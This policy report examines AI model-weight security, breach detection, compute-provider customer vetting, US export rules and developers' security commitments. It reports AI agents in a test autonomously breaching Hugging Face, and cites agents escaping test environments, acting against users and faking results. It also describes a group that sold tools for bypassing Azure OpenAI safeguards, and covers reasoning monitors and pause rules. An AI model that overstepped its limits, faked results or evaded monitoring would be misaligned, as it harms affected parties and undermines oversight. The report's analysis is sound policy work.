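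OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible but hard to judge, because OpenAI designed the system's expansion after seeing the attack and gave no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags every dangerous action is of little use if it also flags thousands of harmless ones. METR's investigation can't settle the question because it did not examine OpenAI's monitoring plans.

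### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one calls a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This probably matters a great deal, because the agents did most of their work there over a weekend.

OpenAI announced a common standard of monitoring across its research systems, more sensors on individual machines, decoys, and automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work. Its monitors of agents' reasoning should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts trigger a call to someone at any hour. If responders can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing tools to stop a class of tests at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

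The rule on pausing is arguably the most important of these changes. In June the test could continue because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop. An hour would also be much faster than the five and a half hours in July. But if the monitors raise many false alarms, the rule will cause many needless pauses, and staff under pressure to finish a training run may become too quick to call an alert false. OpenAI could help outsiders check for both problems by publishing how often responders pause an activity and how often they later reverse a dismissal.

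### How quickly other organisations notice

*M-Trends 2025*, a report by the Google-owned security company Mandiant, covers intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2024. The intruders had been inside the victim's systems for a median of 11 days before the victim found out, and in 57 percent of cases the victim first heard from an outsider. Hugging Face did well by comparison. Mandiant's figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, which may include the longest ones.

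A staged attack avoids that gap because the testers know when they got in. In 2023 a team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA spent about five months inside a federal agency's network without its defenders noticing. A well-resourced organisation can therefore overlook a careful intruder for much longer than a thief would need to copy a model, though one exercise can't show how common such failures are.

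Published figures on detection are much scarcer for AI clusters. OpenAI and Hugging Face have released unusually detailed timelines, but these cover a single noisy attack in which nobody was trying to steal a model's weights. Google took months to act against Linwei Ding, but he copied documents rather than model weights. The most useful missing figures are how long a developer takes to notice someone copying a checkpoint and how much of the file has left the network by then.

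### What the absence of known thefts shows

No theft of model weights has been publicly confirmed, which would be reassuring if victims nearly always discovered and disclosed such thefts. Suppose five thefts have occurred, each with the same independent chance of becoming public.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Chance that all five stay secret |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 50 percent | 3 percent |
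| 10 percent | 59 percent |

If only a tenth of thefts become public, there is a 59 percent chance that five thefts would all stay secret. Someone who initially considered no thefts and five thefts equally likely, and then saw no public reports, should therefore still put the chance of five at 37 percent (0.59 / 1.59). That chance would be close to zero if 80 percent of thefts became public. Nobody knows the true rate, but it may be low, because an owner who still has the original may never notice the copy, and a company that discovers a theft may prefer not to announce it.

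The Hugging Face case suggests that the detection rate could be low. OpenAI's agents took thousands of actions, crashed a server and, according to OpenAI, made little effort to hide from human reviewers, but the company identified its part in the attack only after another victim had gone public. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, argues that it was lucky anyone discovered the incident, and wants mandatory logging for untested models. If a thief copies weights directly from a developer, there may be no second victim to report the theft.

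Other incidents came to light only when somebody looked for them, as with the intrusions Anthropic found in its old test records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents show that serious events can happen on a developer's own machines without the developer knowing, though none of them was a theft of model weights.

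A developer can stage thefts to test whether an absence of alerts is good evidence that nothing has been stolen. It could have a trusted team copy a dummy file the size of a model, by different routes and at different speeds, without warning the responders. If the responders caught 20 out of 20 attempts in time, the developer could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 86 percent of similar thefts (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate would apply only to the methods the testers had thought of, and only until the cluster or the monitoring software changed.

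## Whether compute providers should vet and watch their customers

People can misuse AI without stealing a model. A company that US export controls bar from buying advanced chips can rent them abroad, and a criminal can use a hosted model through someone else's account. Egress limits and guarded buildings don't prevent this, because the machines are serving customers as usual. Some officials and researchers therefore want providers to find out who their customers are and watch for signs of misuse, as banks must.

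Providers differ in how much of their customers' activity they can see. A compute provider that rents out bare machines doesn't normally look at what runs on them, while a company that hosts a model, such as Anthropic or Microsoft, receives every request and can usually read it.

### Checking a large order

Suppose a company that registered in Singapore six months ago wants to rent 2,000 AI chips for three months. A careful provider would check four things:

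1. **Identity.** The provider compares the company's registration papers and its representative's passport with official records, and checks that the payment and login details fit.
2. **Beneficial ownership**, meaning who ultimately owns or controls the company. If an investor owns 60 percent of a firm that owns half of the customer, the investor's indirect share is 30 percent. US banks generally have to identify anyone with 25 percent or more.
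3. **Sanctions and export lists.** Software compares the names with government lists. Common names and variant spellings produce false matches, which staff have to resolve.
4. **The order itself.** At $2.50 per chip per hour, it would cost about $10.8 million. Staff ask how such a young company got the money, what it plans to run and whether it will let anyone else use the machines.

A customer's answer about who else will use the chips is important because a reseller can pass every check and then rent them to someone who would have failed. Shell companies cause a similar problem, since the director who signs may be a hired stand-in for the real owner. Official records often don't help identify that owner, and in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government.

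### What a provider can learn without reading data

A provider has to record how many chips a customer uses, and for how long, in order to send a bill. From this it can estimate the total amount of computing:

C = n × f × u × t

where n is the number of chips, f is each chip's maximum speed, u is the share of that speed the customer achieves and t is the time in seconds. Two thousand of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each and 40 percent use, would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is a little under a third of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. The customer can't hide this upper limit by encrypting its data.

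Power use and network traffic give clues about the kind of work. The table shows typical patterns.

| Record | Training a large model | Answering users' requests | Mining cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High, with regular dips while chips exchange results | Rises and falls with demand | High and steady |
| Traffic between machines | Very heavy | Mostly within small groups | Almost none |
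| Traffic with the outside | Little, apart from data deliveries | Many requests and answers | Small, regular messages |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers use such information to keep records and verify what large customers tell them. For example, weeks of heavy traffic among 2,000 chips would cast doubt on a customer's claim to be running a website.

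The clues are less reliable when a customer wants to mislead the provider or does several kinds of work at once. Reinforcement learning, for instance, involves generating many answers during training, so it can resemble both of the first two columns. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, each of which sees only part of it. None of these records shows what a model is for, so training a model to design medicines may look the same as training one to design poisons.

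### Restricted companies that rented chips

In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on a US trade blacklist, was renting NVIDIA chips it could not buy. In 2024 Reuters found public tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted US chips or AI models through cloud services. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, had arranged to use about 2,300 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

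Better identity checks would not necessarily have prevented these deals, because renting was generally lawful. Export rules covered shipping chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces them, had advised that selling computing capacity didn't count as an export. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), data-centre companies built businesses on this distinction by placing chips in less restricted countries and renting them to customers in restricted ones. In INF Tech's case, the Indonesian operator reportedly knew who its customer was.

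More recent cases are still allegations. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using NVIDIA chips in East Asian data centres, but gives no legal outcome.

### The proposal of January 2024

BIS proposed identity checks in January 2024. The rule would have required US infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to identify customers, monitor them and report to the government (Akin Gump, *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Each provider would have needed a written identification programme suited to its risks (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, 2024). Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

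Critics objected to the proposal's cost and scope. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues compared the duties to those of banks and called them potentially burdensome. They pointed out that its definition of infrastructure included domain-name and proxy services, which nobody could use to train a large model.

BIS had not turned the proposal into a final rule by February 2026. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the one on AI in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The other, a 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks, still appears in a March 2026 notice on the emergency on which it is based (Federal Register, 2026). The government may therefore still have a legal basis for requiring identity checks aimed at cyberattacks, but US providers have no general duty of the kind BIS proposed.

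### The rule of November 2026

In November 2026, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to AI chips, which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the computing power of about 750 H100 chips. By the formula above, that many chips could do about a tenth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4 in three months. The limit would therefore obstruct the training of frontier models but allow a good deal of smaller work.

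A data centre that already exceeds the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The duty also applies to operators that had no part in importing the chips, including US companies abroad. An operator whose chips arrived lawfully may need permission before renting them to a new customer.

Under the rule, BIS expects chip suppliers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including their indirect owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve this warning sign before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the provision more strictly, as a presumption that the supplier knows of a violation.

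Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that a licence is also necessary when the customer is an intermediary that uses the computing to train or supply models for a restricted company. But the limit applies to one data centre, or to several "linked" ones that share work as a single system. A company might therefore rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected centres without a licence, provided it didn't combine them to train one model. The rule also regulates only exports and transfers abroad, so it apparently doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where the 2024 proposal would have required checks.

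NVIDIA reportedly uses a cruder test, refusing to sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. This matches an older BIS test for identifying a data centre's main user. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100 chips to a Chinese company would pass NVIDIA's test but exceed the new limit.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. In December 2025 the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) argued that BIS had no authority to require licences for remote access, and that Congress should grant that authority through the Remote Access Security Act. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. BIS then issued the rule without it.

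The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other chip bills, but not this one, to the annual defence act. If it passes, BIS would still have to write the detailed restrictions.

Another rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, lets BIS consider licences to sell chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China. The seller must describe how the buyer checks its customers and list intended remote users from China and several other countries. Buyers that rent out the chips need permission before passing models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. NVIDIA has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so these conditions may provide little evidence of whether such checks work. Malaysia plans to make data centres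 disclose their chip imports and power use, which could help expose false accounts of what a site does.

### Stolen accounts and resold models

Vetting customers does little to stop someone who uses a vetted customer's account. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who broke into cloud accounts through unpatched web software and looked for credentials that gave access to language models. They could then sell access through a reverse proxy, a server that forwards buyers' requests using the stolen credentials. Sysdig estimated that the account's owner could face charges of over $46,000 a day.

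Microsoft took legal action against one such network, which it calls Storm-2139. The group used stolen customer keys to reach Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and sold access to it, along with software for bypassing its safeguards. Buyers used these to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, among other things. Microsoft sued in December 2024, and a court let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer suspects to the police. The seizure disrupted the group, but Microsoft announced no arrests at the time.

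A provider is more likely to detect this if it watches how each account behaves. If a small company's account suddenly receives requests around the clock, in many languages and on unrelated subjects, many strangers may be using it. Spending caps limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft. If an account normally costs $200 a day and the provider stops it at $1,000, the owner loses far less than $46,000. But a cap can also cut off a company whose product has just become popular, so owners need a quick way to raise it that requires more than the key, which a thief may have.

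### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer "to ensure compliance". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

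Anthropic's statement did not explain why it couldn't cut off only foreigners. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reports that this would have required verifying every user's nationality. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that the company had no means of doing so at the time. This explanation is plausible, because a payment card or internet address may suggest where someone lives but wouldn't distinguish a French citizen in Chicago from other customers there. Anthropic also sells to companies whose employees it has no direct contact with, and to software makers whose own users may be unknown to it.

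The government did not accuse particular customers of misuse. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, and replied that it had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Checking customers' passports would not have fixed a weak safeguard, which an American criminal could exploit just as easily.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might have spared American customers the suspension. But they would make it easier for a government to issue similar orders, because fewer of its own citizens would complain. They would also shut out some permitted users. If Anthropic had checked 200 million people and wrongly rejected 1 percent, two million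 permitted users would have lost access. The suspension was temporary, since Hugging Face was able to send requests to Fable in July.

### Privacy and the ability to investigate

Identity checks create a collection of documents that criminals want. In October 2025 the messaging company Discord said a breach at a supplier might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, collected largely to check people's ages. A compute provider can reduce this risk by having a specialist confirm a customer's identity and then delete the passport image, but investigators may later want that image as evidence.

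Usage records are sensitive too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google develop their own models and rent computing to other developers, so a record of a customer's chips and training schedule could help a competitor. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Pooling reports could reveal a customer who divides an order among several providers. Customers would have more reason to accept such reporting if the law limited what officials could do with the reports and let companies challenge mistakes.

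The conflict is sharper for hosted models, because detecting misuse usually means reading requests. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to find and stop attempts to bypass its safeguards, and acknowledges that this is a real disadvantage with customers. Confidential computing can prevent a host from reading requests at all, but it has less effect on a compute provider's oversight, because the provider can still see the bill, power use and amount of traffic.

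A host could run a misuse detector inside the protected hardware and release only its warnings. Customers could verify which detector was running, and nobody would read ordinary conversations. However, staff would not see the text behind a warning, so they would have to suspend some innocent people or ignore some real misuse. Releasing flagged conversations would solve this, but customers would then have to trust that the detector flags very little.

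### What evidence there is that checks work

Supporters argue that providers are a good place to apply rules because large clusters are expensive, easy to spot and concentrated in relatively few companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) says the remote-access bill is urgently needed to fully enforce export controls. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends widening the Senate version because its definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow. Critics expect high costs and expect customers to move to laxer providers. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) says the bill could disrupt compliance systems that companies have built on nearly twenty years of contrary guidance.

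No published study appears to have measured whether vetting compute customers reduces misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, yet it says that Chinese developers collected millions of its models' answers in 2026, partly through fraudulent accounts. This is discouraging, but nobody knows how many other developers the ban deterred.

Research on customer checks is more developed in finance. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers who wanted to stay anonymous and sent thousands of emails to firms that set up companies. International standards required the firms to identify such customers. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, including 22 percent that asked for none. Reminding firms of the standards didn't make them more likely to comply. Firms in tax havens complied more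 often than those in rich countries such as the United States, so laxer compute providers may not be where regulators expect them.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized under 1 percent of the criminal money passing through the financial system. This suggests that bank checks lead to few seizures, but the estimate doesn't measure how much crime they deter. A study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams offers better evidence of an effect. After the country tightened its rules against money laundering in 2008, bank deposits fell in areas with heavy drug trafficking. Banks that had relied on those deposits then lent less in other areas, which hurt small businesses there. The rules therefore seem to have kept some criminal money out of banks, but the study doesn't show that trafficking declined.

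Customers who are turned away may find it harder to replace a large computing order than a bank account. A trafficker who can't use a bank can keep cash, but a developer that loses access to 10,000 advanced chips can't easily replace them. A criminal who loses access to a hosted model can often download an open-weight one instead. Vetting is therefore more promising for large clusters than for ordinary chatbot accounts, and much cheaper, because a provider has far fewer large-cluster customers to examine.

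Researchers could test this by repeating the shell-company experiment with compute providers. With a regulator's permission, they could place large orders through companies whose ownership is hard to trace and count how many providers identify the real owner before switching on the machines.

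## Whether developers and providers will adopt these measures without being made to

Most of the measures described so far cost money, slow research or turn customers away. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, sets out the case for leaving these measures to the companies. Developers already want to protect their main asset and their reputation, the leading ones have money and skilled engineers, and several have published security commitments. Some people, however, expect the first company to slow down to lose ground to its competitors. Others think even willing companies would fall short, because only governments can screen staff against intelligence files or know which foreign agency is planning an attack.

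### Why a developer may spend too little

A developer bears only part of the damage from a theft. In an invented example, a company could spend $200 million a year to cut its yearly chance of having a model stolen from 10 percent to 2 percent. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the spending would save it an average of $80 million a year and make no commercial sense. If the theft would also do $4 billion of damage to other companies and to national security, the same spending would prevent an average of $400 million of harm a year. The usual economic argument for regulation rests on this gap between what the company saves and the total harm prevented.

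Competition widens the gap because, as Mitch and colleagues point out, a developer has less reason to invest in security if it believes its rivals aren't doing so. In August 2026 OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing required. A rival that skipped it would finish in 100 days a run that would take OpenAI about 120 days on the same chips. OpenAI introduced the monitoring to contain its own models, but many controls against theft cause the same kind of delay.

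### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures keep the risk acceptable. The same version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider working for a state. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3.

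Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the model's safeguards than through theft of the model. It also thought that few employees were capable of stealing a model. This argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers but less convincing for a foreign competitor, which needs only one such employee.

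The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its own commitment is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as an industry recommendation. That recommendation covers models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research.

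Anthropic also made some promises that depend on its rivals. If it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risks are contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors have weak security, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances but doesn't commit to one.

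OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that High biological capability triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time. Ideally, a developer should decide what security such a model needs before training one.

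The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security promised | ASL-3, aimed at attackers other than states | The company's own list of controls, with no RAND level | Roughly SL2, SL3 or SL4 |
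| Trigger | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons | "High" capability, for example in biology | Thresholds in biology, hacking and AI research |
| Who decides whether it is enough | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | Strictest promises depend on it | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | SL4 depends on adoption by the whole field |

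The last row best supports the view that competition limits voluntary security, because none of the three competitors, whose policies differ, would promise the most expensive protection regardless of what the others did. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes OpenAI's clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk doesn't rise.

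Outside checks are also limited. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times, and the Trust and the board must both approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its security works.

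The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. GovAI, a governance research institute, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new policy is more realistic, but it gives outsiders much less to hold the company to.

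### What the companies did when security was expensive

Security projects can compete with other work for staff time, and Anthropic's plans for an isolated network are an unusually well-documented example. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in February the company proposed a small research environment to simulate isolated networks and strict physical security. It planned to finish the first phase, a list of the necessary components with rough costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on more basic security improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

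Anthropic (2026) reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* in October that it had broadly completed this phase. Its engineers had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow their work, but had left out the matching physical security in favour of other tasks. The company now plans to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also built a prototype of inference verification that works on its live service, which goes further than the published research. Voluntary goals therefore produced results, although the company could postpone or reduce them when something else seemed more urgent.

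Anthropic could also, by its own estimate, have its most valuable model yet before it finishes the work to protect it. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of basic security improvements by 1 July 2027, yet considers it plausible that its models could automate top-level research as soon as early 2027. In October it expanded this work to include goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the underlying machines, because it is building more of its own facilities.

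After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August, paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, The Next Web reports. Anthropic also moved engineers to security work that month. No law required these expensive decisions, and they are evidence against the claim that companies never slow down. But OpenAI acted after a public failure, and the theft of a model may not lead to one.

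Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, thinks incentives outweigh good intentions. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, he wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. This was a general opinion rather than an account of a particular decision, but other staff had made similar complaints. One of them was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on research at OpenAI in 2023 and that year described the risk of Chinese infiltration in a memo to colleagues. He called it "OpenAI is China’s leading AI lab". OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

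Developers other than OpenAI also have weaknesses. The Indian Express reports that a start-up called Cathedral Systems said in late October that it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records.

Outsiders mostly learn of such incidents when a company, an intruder or a journalist chooses to reveal them. In September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna wrote to five companies to ask about attempts to take their model weights, but companies don't have to answer a letter from one member of Congress.

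### What the law requires for weights

The European Union has the most demanding rules. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must name the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and choose measures to match. The code's examples include a register of every device that stores the weights, background checks on staff with access, and external security reviews. The code doesn't set a RAND security level. It exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is sensible because there is little reason to steal them.

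California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish and follow a plan that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering by outsiders or its own staff. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the developer still decides what to promise. It can also weaken the plan later, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

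New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

| Rule | What a company has to do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Protect the model and its infrastructure adequately | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
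| California's SB 53 | Publish a security plan and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None |

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An external auditor could still be useful if the companies publish its findings, because customers and insurers could then compare one company with another.

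Penalties matter only if they change the developer's calculation. In the earlier example, security cost the company $120 million a year more than it saved. A $1 million fine would barely affect that decision. Under the EU's rules, a company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined $600 million, which might change its decision if it thought an inspector was reasonably likely to find the weakness.

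California's reporting rules also have a large gap, because a developer has to report the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign agency that quietly copies a model might never cause an injury that anyone could trace to the copy. Under the EU code, by contrast, a signatory should report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

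### What made security rules work in other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how US regulators and industry bodies enforce security in nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and government contracting. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI and cybersecurity. They found that effective systems had clear requirements, independent checks, real consequences for failure, and a body with enough authority and staff. Where one of these was weak, more companies ignored the rules.

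AI developers' commitments still depend mostly on self-assessment, and its record in health care and defence is a good reason for scepticism. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess their own compliance with HIPAA, the law that protects patients' records. When it audited a sample, it found widespread failures, and some organisations lacked basic safeguards. Defense Department contractors also vouched for their own security. In 2019 auditors found some without multifactor authentication, and the department now requires many contractors to undergo an outside assessment.

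An inspector needs resources as well as authority. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point there were only 60. AI would be easier to regulate because only a few companies train frontier models. A small agency could visit each of them every year and, as nuclear inspectors do, concentrate on those with repeated or serious problems. Checking every company that hosts a copy of a model would take more staff.

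The electricity industry tried voluntary standards first. After a 1965 blackout cut off more than 30 million people in the United States and Canada, the industry set up a body to improve reliability. Some companies didn't fully follow its standards, because it had no power to compel them. The body asked for that power, and Congress provided it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. An industry group can write useful rules, but this one needed the government's help to make some companies follow them.

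Rules can also produce paperwork instead of security. Payment-card companies use automated scans to check businesses that handle card data, but researchers found that some scanners missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. Officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and some plants considered it irrelevant. Detailed AI rules would go out of date much sooner, and a patching deadline written into law in 2024 would already be obsolete.

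Regulators could instead specify the result and let each company choose the method. The chemical rules set 18 such objectives, including deterring theft. A university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building could lock that building instead of fencing the whole campus. But a company can use this freedom to do too little, so someone competent has to review its plan. For AI, a law could require protection against a named class of attacker and accept a regularly updated list of controls, such as RAND's, as one way to comply.

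These comparisons are better evidence about compliance than about security. Mitch and colleagues couldn't determine which system prevented the most breaches, because there is too little public data. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers, who know most about what the rules would disrupt.

### Help from governments, and who pays

Whether only governments can supply certain defences is largely a separate question from whether developers must be compelled to adopt security measures. A developer can't buy warnings based on secret intelligence, and private background checks are weaker than official vetting. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the US government share intelligence and give developers more access to its vetting programmes and to the teams that imitate foreign attackers. Developers could accept this help voluntarily and have reasons to do so. Anthropic's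 *Frontier model security* called for the kind of cooperation that banks already have with the government.

Information about attacks is harder to obtain voluntarily, because a company that reports a breach may suffer for it. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about its 2023 break-in, having judged that the intruder had no connection to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have known better. This is one reason for the recommendations that IAPS makes to Western governments:

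- Develop a security standard for AI data centres in stages, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against the most capable states.
- Fund research that companies neglect, such as protecting chips against spying through their emissions.
- Exchange information with AI companies about attacks and near misses.
- Find out which data-centre components come from China, and move their production to more trusted places.

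For the United States, IAPS suggests that NIST write the standard and that the government require incident reports from companies that sell to it. NIST's draft analysis of AI data centres is a step towards such a standard. Purchasing rules have the advantage of being voluntary, but so they don't reach developers that can do without government customers. If the requirements are too strict, more developers will choose to do without those customers.

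A common objection is that strict rules would slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the measure. Requiring a second person's approval before someone opens the weights takes little time, while an air gap could change how a whole company works. A rule that applied to all developers in a large market would remove some of the competitive disadvantage, because none of them could gain time by skipping it. The rule would not bind competitors elsewhere, which is the strongest reason to begin with measures that disrupt work little.

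Small companies object that compliance takes a larger share of their revenue. A standard that costs $5 million a year to meet would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $50 million. Under HIPAA, small medical practices struggled even to complete the required risk assessments, because they had no security specialists. California exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less from its main duties. This exempts most start-ups, but it could also exempt a well-funded one that has trained a frontier model and not yet sold anything.

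Security duties would make more sense if they depended on the model rather than the company's size, which doesn't matter to a thief. A small cloud provider that hosts only freely downloadable models has no secret weights to protect and could be exempt. If it wanted to host a frontier developer's best model, it would have to meet the same standard as Amazon or Microsoft, and the developer could help pay for the security.
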